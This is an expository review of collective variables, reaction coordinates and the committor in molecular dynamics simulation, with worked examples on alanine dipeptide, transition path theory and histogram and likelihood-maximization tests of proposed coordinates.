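# Collective variables and reaction coordinates in molecular simulation, and what they suggest about summarizing neural networks

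## Why molecular simulations are described with a few variables

A collective variable is any function of the positions of a system's atoms that researchers use to describe the system with fewer numbers. Examples include the distance between a drug molecule and the protein it binds, and the angle of twist about a chemical bond. Chemists and physicists use these variables to make sense of computer simulations in which thousands or millions of atoms move at once. A reaction coordinate is a collective variable that measures how far a particular change, such as the folding of a protein, has progressed. It is the horizontal axis of the familiar textbook curve that rises from reactants over a hump and descends to products. Textbooks can leave that axis vague, but a simulation records the position of every atom, so researchers can examine how the reaction coordinate depends on those positions and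 how much information it leaves out.

### Molecular dynamics and the time-scale gap

Molecular dynamics is the standard way to simulate molecules atom by atom. The program stores a position and a velocity for every atom. A force field, which is an energy function with fitted parameters, supplies the force on each atom from its chemical bonds and from the attraction and repulsion of atoms nearby. The program applies Newton's second law to move all the atoms forward by a very short time, recalculates the forces, and repeats. The result is a trajectory, a long series of configurations. (A configuration is the positions of all the atoms at one instant.)

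The time step has to be shorter than the fastest motion in the system. Chemical bonds vibrate within femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so a typical step is one or two femtoseconds. Each step starts from the result of the last, so the steps have to run in order, and adding processors speeds up only the work within a step. The first simulation of a biological molecule, in 1977, followed a small protein in vacuum for 9.2 picoseconds (a picosecond is a thousand femtoseconds), according to *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*.

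Computers have improved enormously since then, but the gap is still wide. Weare and Dinner (2026), in *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, say that atomic-resolution simulations can reach about 10 to 100 microseconds, while the molecular events in their review take from a millisecond to 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours. *Characterizing Machine Learning Force Fields as Emerging Molecular Dynamics Workloads* (2026) cites a speed of 687 nanoseconds of simulated time per day for 82,000 atoms on ordinary graphics processors. At that speed, simulating one millisecond takes about four years.

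Special-purpose machines are much faster. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) described a 512-node computer that simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds per day. At that rate, simulating a millisecond takes ten days, and a full second would take 27 years. Few people can use such a machine. According to the National Academies' *Proposal Evaluation for Allocation of Supercomputing Time* (2026), American academics requested about 483 days on a smaller, 64-node version, but the committee had about 330 to allocate and could give each project at most 9.1.

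Hénin, Lelièvre and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced sampling methods for molecular dynamics simulations*, list three main limits of molecular dynamics: the force field may be inaccurate, the simulated time may be too short, and the trajectory is high-dimensional, noisy and hard to interpret. A system of 82,000 atoms has 246,000 coordinates in every frame. Even with unlimited computer time, a researcher would need to reduce these to something a person can plot.

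### Temperature, probability and metastable states

A molecule at a fixed temperature constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings. The thermal energy kT, which is Boltzmann's constant k multiplied by the absolute temperature T, sets the scale of this exchange. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, kT is 2.49 kilojoules per mole, or about 0.6 kilocalories per mole. The molecule often gains or loses a few kT, but rarely much more.

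The Boltzmann distribution makes this exact. If U(R) is the potential energy of a configuration R, then at equilibrium its probability is

P(R) = e^(−U(R)/kT) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A configuration with kT more energy than another is 2.7 times less probable. One with 10 kT more is about 22,000 times less probable. What matters in practice is the total probability of a whole region of similar configurations, and a region can have a high total because its energy is low or because it contains a great many configurations. The second effect is entropy. It is the reason proteins unfold when heated: the loose chain has higher energy but vastly more shapes open to it.

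For most molecules of interest, this probability is concentrated in a few regions, with almost none between them. A system that enters one of these regions stays there for a long time, so the region is called a metastable state. Hédin and Lelièvre (2018) make this more precise in *gen.parRep* by requiring that the system usually take much longer to leave the region than to reach a local equilibrium inside it. Once the system has reached that equilibrium, its behavior no longer depends on how it entered, and its chance of leaving in the next nanosecond is the same however long it has been there.

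This clumping is the main reason to hope that a few variables will be enough. Hénin and colleagues point out that projecting a system onto a low-dimensional surface can succeed because the distribution is so peaked. Most of the 246,000 coordinates only fluctuate within whichever state the system occupies. A good summary has to identify that state and track the rare transitions out of it.

### Alanine dipeptide and the free-energy surface

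The usual first example is alanine dipeptide, which *Efficient estimation of rare-event kinetics* (2014) calls the "long-serving laboratory rat" of molecular dynamics. It is a single alanine, one of the amino acids that make up proteins, with a small chemical cap at each end so that it resembles a short piece of protein backbone. It has 22 atoms and therefore 66 coordinates. The data set used in *Leveraging Transformer Models to Capture Multi-Scale Dynamics in Biomolecules by Nano-GPT* (Zeng, Zhang and Yao, 2025) also contains 888 water molecules, which brings the total to about 8,000 coordinates.

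Chemists nearly always reduce all this to two dihedral angles, which measure the twist about a bond. φ (phi) is the twist about the bond between the backbone nitrogen and the central carbon, and ψ (psi) is the twist about the bond between the central carbon and the next backbone carbon. Bond lengths hardly change, while rotation about these two bonds is slow and changes the molecule's shape. On a plot of ψ against φ, the molecule in vacuum has a state called C7eq near φ = −75°, ψ = 100°, another called C5 close beside it, and a third called C7ax on the far side of the plot, near φ = 60°, ψ = −60°.

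To turn the map into a landscape, take a collective variable s, which may be one angle or the pair of them, and let P(s) be its equilibrium probability: the sum of the Boltzmann probabilities of all the configurations that share the value s. The free-energy surface is

F(s) = −kT ln P(s)

F(s) is lower for more probable values of s. A value that occurs a hundred times less often than another lies 4.6 kT higher. In the simplest case, a researcher obtains F(s) by running a long simulation, making a histogram of s and taking the logarithm. P(s) depends on the number of configurations at each value of s as well as their energies. Zhu, Trizio and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* that F(s) therefore includes entropy and is usually far smoother than the energy of the atoms.

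Under this definition, s can be any function of the configuration, because any such function has a histogram and therefore a free-energy surface. This includes functions unrelated to the process of interest, so a clean curve with two valleys and a hump between them is weak evidence that s was a good choice.

### How barrier height sets the waiting time

To get from one valley to another the system has to pass through improbable configurations, and the wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier:

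waiting time ≈ τ₀ · e^(ΔF/kT)

Here ΔF is the height of the barrier above the valley floor, and τ₀ is a much shorter time that depends on the shape of the landscape and the friction. Each extra kT of barrier height multiplies the wait by 2.7. At 300 kelvin, an extra 1.4 kilocalories per mole multiplies it by ten.

Hédin and Lelièvre measured one such wait. They simulated alanine dipeptide in vacuum for 162 microseconds, or about 81 billion steps of 2 femtoseconds, and saw 533 passages from the C7eq side of the map to C7ax. The average wait was 304 nanoseconds. The crossing itself is brief, so nearly all of the computer time goes into waiting for it. The barrier between C5 and C7eq is only 1 to 2 kilocalories per mole, and earlier studies they cite found that this passage takes about 3 to 4 picoseconds. The two passages therefore differ in speed by a factor of roughly 100,000. If τ₀ is about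 the same for both, the formula gives this factor for a barrier only 11.5 kT higher, or about 7 kilocalories per mole. Raising the higher barrier by the same amount again would lengthen the wait to 30 milliseconds, which is too long to simulate directly for anything but a toy system.

A deep valley is not always the hardest to leave, because the time a molecule stays in a valley depends on the barriers around it, while the valley's population depends on how its free energy compares with that of the others. In a study of alanine dipeptide, *Exploring the Free Energy Landscape* (2009) found that the two valleys with positive φ had the highest free energies, so the molecule was seldom in them, but they had the longest dwell times. The more populated valleys are next to one another and separated by low barriers, so the molecule moves quickly among them.

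### Order parameters and reaction coordinates

The literature uses three overlapping names for these variables. "Collective variable" is the broadest term and implies nothing about quality. An order parameter is a collective variable that takes different values in different states. For example, the sign of φ is a reasonable order parameter for C7eq and C7ax. A reaction coordinate must also give sensible values in the rarely visited configurations between states. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) describes it as a single collective variable that quantifies progress, and adds that its measurement should be "dynamically informative". The committor defines this progress exactly, as the probability that the system, starting from a given configuration, will reach the product state before the reactant state.

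Papers don't all follow the definition above. Many call φ and ψ reaction coordinates out of habit, while others are stricter. For example, Meloni, Camilloni and Tiana (2016), in *Properties of low-dimensional collective variables in the molecular dynamics of biopolymers*, reserve the term for a variable whose motion obeys a particular equation.

### Motion along a single variable

That equation describes overdamped Langevin dynamics. Think of a grain of pollen in thick syrup on a hilly surface. The slope pulls it downhill, the syrup stops it the moment the pull ceases, and molecules knock it about at random. For a collective variable s the free-energy surface takes the place of the hills, and all the coordinates that the summary omits take the place of the syrup:

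ds/dt = −(D/kT) · dF/ds + √(2D) · η(t)

The first term is the drift down the slope of F. The second is the random part, where η(t) is noise that averages to zero and is uncorrelated from one instant to the next. The diffusion coefficient D sets how fast s wanders. D is constant here; if it varied with s, the equation would need another term. "Overdamped" means that friction is strong enough for inertia not to matter. The equation depends only on the present value of s, not on its past values.

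If a variable moves like this, one curve and one number replace thousands of coordinates. This requires meeting a demanding condition. According to Meloni and colleagues, s must capture the slowest motions of the system, so that everything else has time to run through all its accessible arrangements before s changes noticeably. Otherwise, one value of s can correspond to several well-separated groups of configurations, each with its own force, and how s evolves then depends on which group the system is in.

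The equation's long-run distribution is proportional to e^(−F/kT), whatever the value of D. Doubling D halves every waiting time but leaves F unchanged. So even in this ideal case, neither the populations nor a plot of the landscape is enough to determine the rates.

### Two jobs for one summary

A few variables can be used to describe a molecule's equilibrium populations, meaning how much of the time it spends in each state and how that changes with temperature or a mutation. They can also be used to predict transitions between states, including when they happen, by what route, and what a molecule caught halfway will do next. An order parameter is enough to describe populations, but it may not predict transitions, which require a reaction coordinate.

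Alanine dipeptide in water shows that a few variables can give the right populations without fully describing how a molecule changes shape. *Escaping free-energy minima*, which introduced a widely used method for pushing simulations over barriers, computed the free-energy surface over the angles φ and ψ, averaging over the water, and reproduced an earlier profile along ψ to within 0.2 kilocalories per mole, a third of kT. The same paper warns that the two angles do not completely describe the change of shape, because the real reaction coordinate should also take the surrounding water into account.

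Meloni and colleagues tested the difference more directly, on a helix and a hairpin taken from a small protein. One variable they used was Q, the fraction of the folded structure's contacts that are present. They collected groups of 500 configurations with nearly the same Q and started 300 short simulations from each configuration. If Q obeyed the Langevin equation, all 500 configurations in a group would have the same average drift. The spread among them was about as large as the average for the group. For a second variable, which measures the overall deviation from the folded shape, the spread was several times larger than the average. Yet when they averaged over each group, the resulting force roughly matched the slope of the equilibrium free energy, with errors of at most about half the force.

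They then simulated the hairpin with the one-variable equation and compared the results with the full model. The overall folding time was similar, but the variation from run to run was orders of magnitude greater with the one-variable equation. They used a simplified protein without explicit water, so the figures may not carry over to other systems. Still, it is easy to see why the folding time matched better than the variation. A free energy is an average over every configuration with the same value of s, so it hides the differences among the individual configurations that a single trajectory passes through.

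Errors of this kind can be large in calculations of reaction rates. Transition state theory, the classic method, estimates the rate from how often a system at equilibrium crosses a dividing line at the top of the barrier. A poor coordinate puts the line in the wrong place, and after most crossings the system turns straight back without completing the reaction. *Unbiased molecular dynamics for the direct determination of catalytic reaction times* (2025) warns that the computed rate can then be orders of magnitude too high. A correction factor can account for the failed crossings, but estimating it becomes impractical when so few crossings succeed.

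## The committor as the exact measure of progress

The committor q(x) is defined using two regions of configurations, the reactant state A and the product state B. If many trajectories start from configuration x with random velocities typical of the temperature, q(x) is the fraction that reach B before A. For example, if q = 0.9 for a partly folded protein, nine out of ten trajectories from that configuration will fold before they unfold. The committor is 0 throughout A and 1 throughout B. The configurations with q = 1/2 make up the transition state ensemble, and this definition requires no prior idea of the mechanism.

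The committor is older than molecular simulation. *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (2024) traces it to Lars Onsager, who in 1938 studied whether two oppositely charged ions in a gas recombine or drift apart for good. If only their electrical attraction acts on them, a pair at separation r escapes with probability e^(−r₀/r), where r₀ is the distance at which the attraction energy equals kT. At that distance, 37% of pairs escape. In 1978 Nico van Kampen generalized the idea as the "splitting probability" between two stable states. According to *Transition rate theory, spectral analysis, and reactive paths* (Roux, 2022), it resurfaced in the late 1990s. Du, Pande and colleagues applied it to protein folding in 1998, and folding researchers still call it p-fold.

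### Why the committor stays constant on average

Start a trajectory at x, outside both states, and let it run for a very short time τ. Each run ends at a different configuration. If the dynamics are Markovian, so that the future depends only on the present configuration, the chance of reaching B first from the new configuration y is q(y), however the system got there. The chance at the start must equal the average of these later chances:

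q(x) = average of q(x_τ) over trajectories that start at x

For example, if q(x) = 0.3 and half of the short runs lead to configurations with q = 0.2, the other half must lead to configurations where q averages 0.4. The committor fluctuates along a single trajectory, but its expected change is zero until the trajectory reaches A or B.

Subtracting q(x) from both sides, dividing by τ and letting τ shrink to zero gives

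Lq = 0 outside A and B, with q = 0 on A and q = 1 on B

L is the generator of the dynamics. For any function f, Lf(x) is the average rate at which f changes along trajectories leaving x. Other predictions obey similar equations. For example, Weare and Dinner note that the average time m(x) needed to reach B satisfies Lm = −1, because the remaining time falls by one unit for every unit that passes.

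### The committor in one dimension

For overdamped motion along a single variable x, with free energy F(x) and diffusion coefficient D(x), the equation becomes

e^(F/kT) · d/dx [ D · e^(−F/kT) · dq/dx ] = 0

The quantity in brackets must therefore have the same value everywhere, which makes the slope of q proportional to e^(F/kT)/D. If the reactant state ends at a and the product state begins at b, integrating the slope gives

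q(x) = ∫ₐˣ (e^(F/kT)/D) dy / ∫ₐᵇ (e^(F/kT)/D) dy

Suppose first that F is flat and D is constant. Then q(x) = (x − a)/(b − a), which is linear in x, so a system a third of the way from a to b has a one-in-three chance of reaching B first.

If the interval runs from 0 to 1 and a plateau 10 kT high covers its middle tenth, the integrand is about 22,000 on the plateau and 1 elsewhere, so the whole integral is about 2,203. At the foot of the plateau the system has covered 45% of the distance, but q is only 0.45/2,203, or about 0.0002. At the far edge q is 0.9998. Nearly all the progress, measured by the chance of success, happens on the barrier. The same is true of a high barrier with a parabolic top. On the product side, q is 0.84 where F is half a kT below the summit and 0.98 where F is 2 kT below.

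Slow diffusion has a similar effect to a barrier. If F is flat but D is half as large in the right half of the interval, q at the midpoint falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Many researchers leave D out of the formula because a constant D cancels, but this can be a mistake. Chodera and Pande (2011), in *Splitting probabilities as a test of reaction coordinate choice in single-molecule experiments*, analyzed a DNA hairpin held between two laser-trapped beads and found that D varied markedly with the distance between the beads.

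### Transition path theory and the rate

E and Vanden-Eijnden (2006), in *Towards a Theory of Transition Paths*, used the committor to build transition path theory, a statistical account of what a system does during a transition. Its basic formula is for the probability of finding the system at x while it is on its way from A to B:

P(x) · q(x) · (1 − q(x))

Metzner, Schütte and Vanden-Eijnden (2006) explain each factor in *Illustration of transition path theory on a collection of simple examples*. P(x) is the equilibrium probability of being at x. From there, the system must reach B next, with probability q. It must also have come from A last, with probability 1 − q, because equilibrium motion is statistically the same when run backward. Counting paths in both directions doubles the result, so when the system is at a point where q = 1/2, it is on a transition path half the time.

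E and Vanden-Eijnden illustrate the formula with a particle in a landscape of two valleys. When the particle is outside A and B, it is usually near one of the valley floors, on an excursion that won't reach the other valley. But during transitions, it spends most of its time around the pass between the valleys.

The theory also gives the number of transitions from A to B per unit time:

rate = average of D · |∇q|² over the equilibrium distribution

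Here ∇q is the gradient of q with respect to all the coordinates, and D is the same in every direction. Dividing this rate by the fraction of time during which the system has visited A more recently than B gives the usual rate constant.

Suppose a researcher does not know q and puts in a guess u that is 0 on A and 1 on B. Write R[u] for the average of D|∇u|², and split u into q plus the error u − q. Expanding the square gives R[q], R[u − q] and a cross term. The cross term is zero because Lq = 0 between the states and the error vanishes on them. This leaves

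R[u] = true rate + R[u − q]

The last term is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so every wrong guess overestimates the rate. The size of the overestimate measures the error in the guess. Of two guesses, the one that gives the lower rate is better, and we can tell this without knowing the true q. In the plateau example, guessing a straight line for q gives a rate about 2,000 times too high, because most of the line's change happens where the system spends its time instead of on the barrier.

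The bound requires reversible dynamics, meaning that the equilibrium motion looks the same in both directions of time. A system driven by an outside energy source breaks this condition. Transition path theory still applies, but it needs a separate "backward" committor, which is the probability that the system last came from A.

### The case for calling it the ideal coordinate

Many researchers regard the committor q as the ideal reaction coordinate, and *Nucleation pathway and kinetics of phase-separating active Brownian particles* (2016) calls it the exact one. Thermal noise decides whether a given configuration goes on to react, so the most anyone can know in advance is the probability that it will. If the dynamics are Markovian, knowing the trajectory's history does not improve this prediction. If progress toward the product means a higher probability of reaching it, a perfect reaction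 coordinate must rank configurations in the same order as q. It may use a different scale, but if it reverses the order of two configurations, it is wrong about which is further along.

The claim about meaning is the most open to question, because progress could also mean time remaining, and two configurations with the same q may need very different times to reach B. Lu and Vanden-Eijnden (2014), in *Exact Dynamical Coarse-Graining Without Time-Scale Separation*, largely answer this objection. Because q has no drift, its motion is pure noise, stronger in some configurations than in others. Averaging the noise strength over all configurations with the same q produces a one-variable diffusion equation, which they prove gives the exact average time to travel between any two values of q. *Nonequilibrium Optimal Reaction Coordinates for Diffusion* (2023) adds the average duration of the transition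 paths to the exact results for equilibrium dynamics.

None of this requires q to be a slow variable, which is the condition Meloni and colleagues set for a one-variable equation. However, only the averages are exact. The travel times in the one-variable equation can have the wrong spread, so q fully summarizes where a trajectory will end up but only partly summarizes when it will get there.

### Dependence on the end states

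*Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* disputes that the committor q is the exact reaction coordinate, because q depends on the end states A and B, which researchers choose. One researcher might define a folded protein by its native contacts and another by its deviation from a crystal structure. These definitions give slightly different committors, and there is no physical basis for choosing between them. The paper instead proposes a coordinate that needs no end states, the single function of the configuration that best predicts the system's future in the worst case. This function is the slowest eigenfunction of the dynamics, the pattern of departure from equilibrium that takes longest to fade.

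The one-dimensional formula shows when the objection matters. In the plateau example, moving the edge of the reactant state from 0 to 0.3 changes q by less than 0.0002 anywhere. On a flat profile, the same move lowers q at the midpoint from 0.50 to 0.29. The choice of boundary therefore has little effect on q when A and B are truly metastable, as *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* acknowledges. The paper says, without proof, that the two coordinates should nearly agree in that case. Roux gives an approximate formula in which q is the slowest eigenfunction, shifted and rescaled. He also points out that the slowest process in a molecule with many states may be irrelevant to the reaction under study, and that choosing A and B keeps the analysis on that reaction.

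This is a good defense for a reaction with two clear states. It is weaker for a protein with a rough energy landscape and no clear boundary around its unfolded state, because a researcher may already need a good coordinate to find the states.

### A probability without a mechanism

A committor value of q = 0.5 for a configuration of atoms doesn't show which bond has to rotate next. *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* (2020) raises this objection and uses the committor only to evaluate other, more physical variables.

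Transition path theory partly addresses this. The gradient of q, multiplied by P and D, gives the net flow of transition paths at every point. Following this flow from A to B shows the routes the reaction takes. Metzner and colleagues explain how to find the tube of configurations that carries, say, 80% of the flow, though someone still has to describe that tube in chemical terms.

Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction*, studied how retinal, the light-sensitive molecule of the eye, twists about one of its double bonds over a barrier of roughly 100 kilojoules per mole, or 40 kT at room temperature. They fitted a neural network to the outcomes of short trajectories and then searched for compact formulas that reproduced its committor. The formulas had to couple four dihedral angles around the bond, rather than use a single angle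 as the obvious coordinate, to reproduce the S-shaped route that the transition paths follow. The path of lowest free energy does not show this route. So a committor can lead to a mechanism, but extracting it takes a separate step, here the search for formulas. Weare and Dinner caution that the list of candidate variables limits how accurate such readable models can be.

### As many variables as the molecule

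q is one number, but it depends on every coordinate in the system. Solving Lq = 0 on a grid with ten points per coordinate would take 10⁶⁶ points for alanine dipeptide in vacuum. Running repeated trajectories gives q for only one configuration at a time. The variational principle does not remove the difficulty, because a good guess must already follow the right route from A to B. Petersen, Lichtinger and Covino (2026) observe in *Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions* that this route is what the researcher was trying to find.

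They expect a molecule's committor to depend on only a few collective motions, so they build the guess by adding up simple functions that each vary along one direction only. A single direction rarely separates A from B, so these functions fail to be 0 on one state and 1 on the other. Petersen and colleagues therefore measure the difference between a guess's average value where transition paths enter B and its average value where those paths leave A. They prove that R[u] divided by the square of this difference is still never below the true rate. In practice they have to approximate the difference from equilibrium samples, so the bound is no longer strict. They used this method to estimate the committor of villin HP-35, a small protein, from 350 features based on its torsion angles.

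The high dimension is a serious practical problem, but q can still serve as a standard. A researcher can use two or three variables and judge them by how closely they reproduce q.

### Velocities in fast reactions

The most serious objection is to the Markovian premise, because real atoms have inertia. A molecule at the top of a barrier that is already moving toward the product has a better than even chance of reaching it, whatever its configuration. In such cases the odds depend on both positions and velocities, so the exact committor is a function q(x, v).

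How much velocity matters depends on friction. *Variational deep learning of equilibrium transition path ensembles* (2023) computed q(x, v) for a particle crossing a barrier. Velocity made little difference at a friction of 1.0, in the model's units, but a large difference at 0.1, where a particle moving the right way was likely to react even before it reached the top. The effect also occurs beyond toy models. *Data-driven path collective variables* (2023) studied pairs of small ions coming together in water and concluded that inertia prevents any coordinate based on structure alone from reproducing the committor optimally. Töpfer and colleagues expect the same problem in most chemical reactions, because their barriers are steep and narrow. But in protein folding and similar changes, the molecule crosses a broad barrier slowly enough to lose its initial velocity on the way.

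The usual remedy is to average over velocities, as the definition at the start of this section does. *Iterative Neural Variational Solver of Committor Function in Under-damped Langevin Dynamics* (2026) shows that the position-only committor of overdamped dynamics is the leading approximation at high friction, with corrections that become significant at moderate and low friction. *Approximating committor functions* (2026) says that overdamped dynamics are a poor model of most systems in chemistry and biology, but that researchers often still consider the overdamped committor a good collective variable. Töpfer and colleagues' work on retinal supports this view. They simulated the molecule in vacuum, with no solvent to provide friction, and still learned a useful committor from positions alone. They even attribute the S-shaped route to the different masses of the moving groups, which is an effect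 of inertia.

A committor averaged over velocities is still a well-defined probability, but a forecast that also used the velocities could be better. For fast reactions, the exact measure of progress is q(x, v), which has twice as many variables.

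## Testing whether a proposed coordinate is good enough

Estimating the committor q for every configuration of a molecule takes too much computation, but a researcher can test a proposed coordinate s by estimating q for a few hundred chosen configurations. If s is a good reaction coordinate, configurations with the same value of s should have nearly the same q, regardless of their other coordinates.

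### The histogram test

The researcher picks the value of s where the transition state is supposed to be, usually the top of the free-energy barrier. The researcher then runs a simulation with a stiff restraint that holds s near that value while everything else moves freely, and saves several hundred configurations. To estimate q for each configuration, the researcher launches M short trajectories from it and calculates the fraction that reach B before A. If the coordinate is good, a histogram of these estimates has one narrow peak at 1/2.

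The mean of the histogram is not enough to show that a coordinate is good. Suppose half the configurations have q = 0.05 and the other half have q = 0.95. The mean is 0.5, as it would be for a perfect coordinate, but none of the configurations is a transition state. Almost certainly, the first half will fall back to the reactant and the second half will go on to the product, because they differ in some variable missing from s. *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* points out that a flat histogram, with every committor value from 0 to 1 equally common, also has a mean of 0.5.

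Table salt in water comes close to the two-peaked case. The distance between a sodium ion and a chloride ion is the obvious coordinate for their separation, and its free-energy curve has a clear barrier at 3.6 ångströms (0.36 nanometers). But in earlier studies reviewed by Mori, Okazaki and colleagues (2026) in *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis*, configurations near the top of that barrier mostly had committors near 0 or 1. The outcome depends on how the surrounding water is arranged, including whether a water molecule bridges the two ions.

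Some simple coordinates pass such tests. Sagresti, Peri and colleagues (2022) studied how water molecules enter and leave the layer next to a metal ion such as calcium, using the number of water molecules in that layer as their coordinate (*Stochastic Model of Solvent Exchange in the First Coordination Shell*). They launched 100 trajectories from each of about 1,200 configurations near a barrier top and concluded that the count is a physically sound reaction coordinate.

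### Shooting error and true spread

Launching M trajectories from one configuration is like tossing a biased coin M times, so the standard error of the estimate is

√( q(1 − q) / M )

For M = 100, the standard error is 0.05 at q = 0.5 and 0.022 at q = 0.05 or 0.95. With a hundred trajectories, we can therefore easily distinguish the two groups in the example from real transition states, but not q = 0.48 from q = 0.52. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories.

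*Obtaining reaction coordinates by likelihood maximization* (Peters and Trout, 2006) shows a single committor histogram that took 32,000 trajectories. Running fewer trajectories per configuration makes the histogram wider, even for a perfect coordinate. If every configuration has a committor q of exactly 0.5 and M = 10 trajectories are run from each, the estimates of q still have a standard deviation of 0.16.

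Peters (2010), in *p(TP|q) peak maximization*, gives a way to subtract this noise. If the estimates have mean m and variance v, the variance of the true committors is

σ² = ( M·v − m(1 − m) ) / (M − 1)

In the case just described, v is 0.025 and the formula gives σ = 0, as it should. For the two-peaked example with M = 10, v is about 0.207 and σ is 0.45. A flat distribution has σ = 0.29. Peters suggests σ below 0.15 as a minimal standard, since a recognizable peak only begins to appear at that value. He also says the correction usually cuts the number of trajectories by more than a factor of ten.

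The spread also affects the probability that a system with a given value of s is on a transition path. For diffusive motion, Peters shows that this probability is 2[m(1 − m) − σ²]. It is 0.5 for a perfect coordinate at its transition value and 0.095 in the two-peaked example. Peters used the formula to calculate σ from published results on protein folding. One protein's coordinate had a σ of 0.12, which meets the standard, and another's had a σ of 0.23, which does not.

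The configurations must come from the equilibrium distribution at the chosen value of s. If they came from successful transitions instead, the extra factor of q(1 − q) from transition path theory would turn a flat histogram into a hump centered on 1/2, making a poor coordinate look good.

Most published tests check a coordinate only at its transition value, but a coordinate can be accurate there and wrong elsewhere. Peters gives the example of methane hopping between cages in an icy solid called a hydrate. A straight-line coordinate and a curved one shared the same transition surface by symmetry, so a histogram test there could not have distinguished them. But the straight one did not follow the route out of a shallow intermediate state, and free-energy calculations that used it gave results that depended on the direction of travel. The curved one did not have this problem. The remedy is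 to repeat the test at other values of s, where a good coordinate should give a histogram with a narrow peak at a different committor value.

### What the tests found for alanine dipeptide

In 2000, Bolhuis, Dellago and Chandler applied the histogram test to alanine dipeptide. The molecule's free-energy surface over φ and ψ has a saddle point between C7eq and C7ax. But in vacuum, configurations near the saddle had committors spread almost uniformly from 0 to 1, as Mori and colleagues recount. The histogram peaked at 1/2 only when Bolhuis and colleagues included a third dihedral angle, θ, which describes a twist at the neighboring peptide bond. Chemists usually treat that bond as nearly rigid. φ and θ, but not ψ, turned out to determine the committor. *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* says that the role of θ remained a puzzle for over 15 years.

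Chandler's group studied a different transition in water, from C7eq to a helical shape called αR. The molecule's own coordinates could not determine the committor, so the reaction coordinate had to include the water. The group tried several ideas but never found the right variable.

Ma and Dinner found one in 2005 by automating the search. They calculated committors once, for a fixed set of configurations spread evenly between q = 0 and q = 1, and made a long list of candidate variables. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far, picked combinations from the list, and a small neural network measured how well each combination predicted the committors. The variable that the earlier work had missed was a torque, which makes physical sense but which few people would have guessed. The electric forces from all the water molecules in the simulation box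 add up to a twist that pushes the molecule toward αR.

Later work supports the result in vacuum. Mori and colleagues describe a study that ran 100 trajectories from each of 2,000 configurations and considered 45 dihedral angles as candidates. The configurations with q near 1/2 were widely scattered on a plot of ψ against φ but lay along a tilted line on a plot of θ against φ. *Iterative Neural Variational Solver of Committor Function in Under-damped Langevin Dynamics* recovered the same nearly linear relation from a learned committor, and still launched trajectories to check it.

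Mori and colleagues also report a study of the passage from negative to positive φ in water. The important variables there were φ, ψ and the electric potential that the water creates at one hydrogen atom near the end of the molecule. In vacuum, ψ hardly matters to this passage. A successful test therefore supports a coordinate only for the transition and environment tested.

### Likelihood maximization

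The histogram test needs a new set of configurations for every coordinate a researcher proposes. Peters and Trout's method, called "aimless shooting", collects the data once and uses it to compare many candidates. They begin with a trajectory that connects A and B, choose a point near its middle, draw new random velocities and run the motion forward and backward in time. If the new trajectory also connects the two states, it replaces the old one. The starting points stay close to the transition region, even though no one has specified where it is, because trajectories that start elsewhere rarely connect A and B.

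Each shot is a committor estimate with M = 1. It is nearly worthless alone, but thousands of shots together can show which variables predict the outcomes. Peters and Trout combine candidate variables s₁, s₂ and so on into a trial coordinate r and assume that the committor rises smoothly along it:

r = α₀ + α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + …

q(r) = ½ (1 + tanh r)

The likelihood of the data is the product of q(r) for every shot that ended in B and 1 − q(r) for every shot that ended in A. A computer adjusts the α's to maximize this product. A coordinate with no information would predict 1/2 every time, so each shot would add ln 0.5, or about −0.69, to the log-likelihood. Better predictions bring the total closer to zero.

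Adding variables can only improve the fit, so Peters and Trout need a rule for when to stop. They use the Bayesian information criterion, which requires an extra variable to raise the log-likelihood by at least half the logarithm of the number of outcomes, or 4.6 for 10,000 outcomes. They tried the method on the Ising model, a grid of "spins" that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbors. When the grid starts with its spins down and an outside field favors up, it flips only after a cluster of up spins grows past a critical size. They found that the cluster's surface area matters as well as its size, and that more surface makes a cluster more stable in two dimensions but less stable in three.

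The method only ranks the candidates it is given, and the best of them may still be poor. Mori and colleagues describe a neural network trained on a close relative of this likelihood, with 1,296 descriptors of the water around a sodium and a chloride ion as its inputs. The fit looked successful on average, because the network's coordinate followed the expected S-shaped curve, but a histogram showed that configurations it placed at the transition state had committors spread widely between 0 and 1. The researchers suspect that the network had too many inputs and that the descriptors missed part of the water's rearrangement.

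Lechner, Rogal and colleagues (2010), in *Nonlinear reaction coordinate analysis in the reweighted path ensemble*, raise two further problems. Aimless shooting gives information only near the transition state, and researchers usually combine the variables linearly. In their example, the route is shaped like a letter z. The system moves forward in x, back as it crosses the barrier, then forward again, so no linear combination of x and y can follow the whole route. They replace the linear combination with a flexible chain of points and fit it to data from the entire path.

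### Testing a coordinate without relaunching trajectories

Single-molecule experiments record one long series of values of s, such as the length of a stretched DNA strand, but they cannot return the molecule to exactly the same configuration a hundred times. Chodera and Pande proposed a test that needs only this recording. They place a boundary at each end of the range of s and, for every moment when the recording passes through a given value, note which boundary the molecule reaches next. The fraction that reach the product boundary first is the observed splitting probability at that value. They then estimate F(s) and D(s) from the same recording and calculate the predicted splitting probability from the one-dimensional committor formula. If the two curves differ by more than the statistical error, the motion of s is not simple diffusion on F(s).

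Chodera and Pande first tried this on a simulated particle in a two-dimensional landscape with two valleys. The free-energy profiles along x and y each had two clean wells, but for both coordinates the predicted curve was far from the observed one. For a diagonal coordinate that runs more directly between the valleys, the curves agreed within the error. In the DNA hairpin experiment, the curves disagreed for lengths between 535 and 545 nanometers when they assumed a constant D. Letting D vary with length removed most of the disagreement, but not all. One possible cause is the long DNA handles that join the hairpin to the beads, since the experiment measures the distance between the beads and not the hairpin itself.

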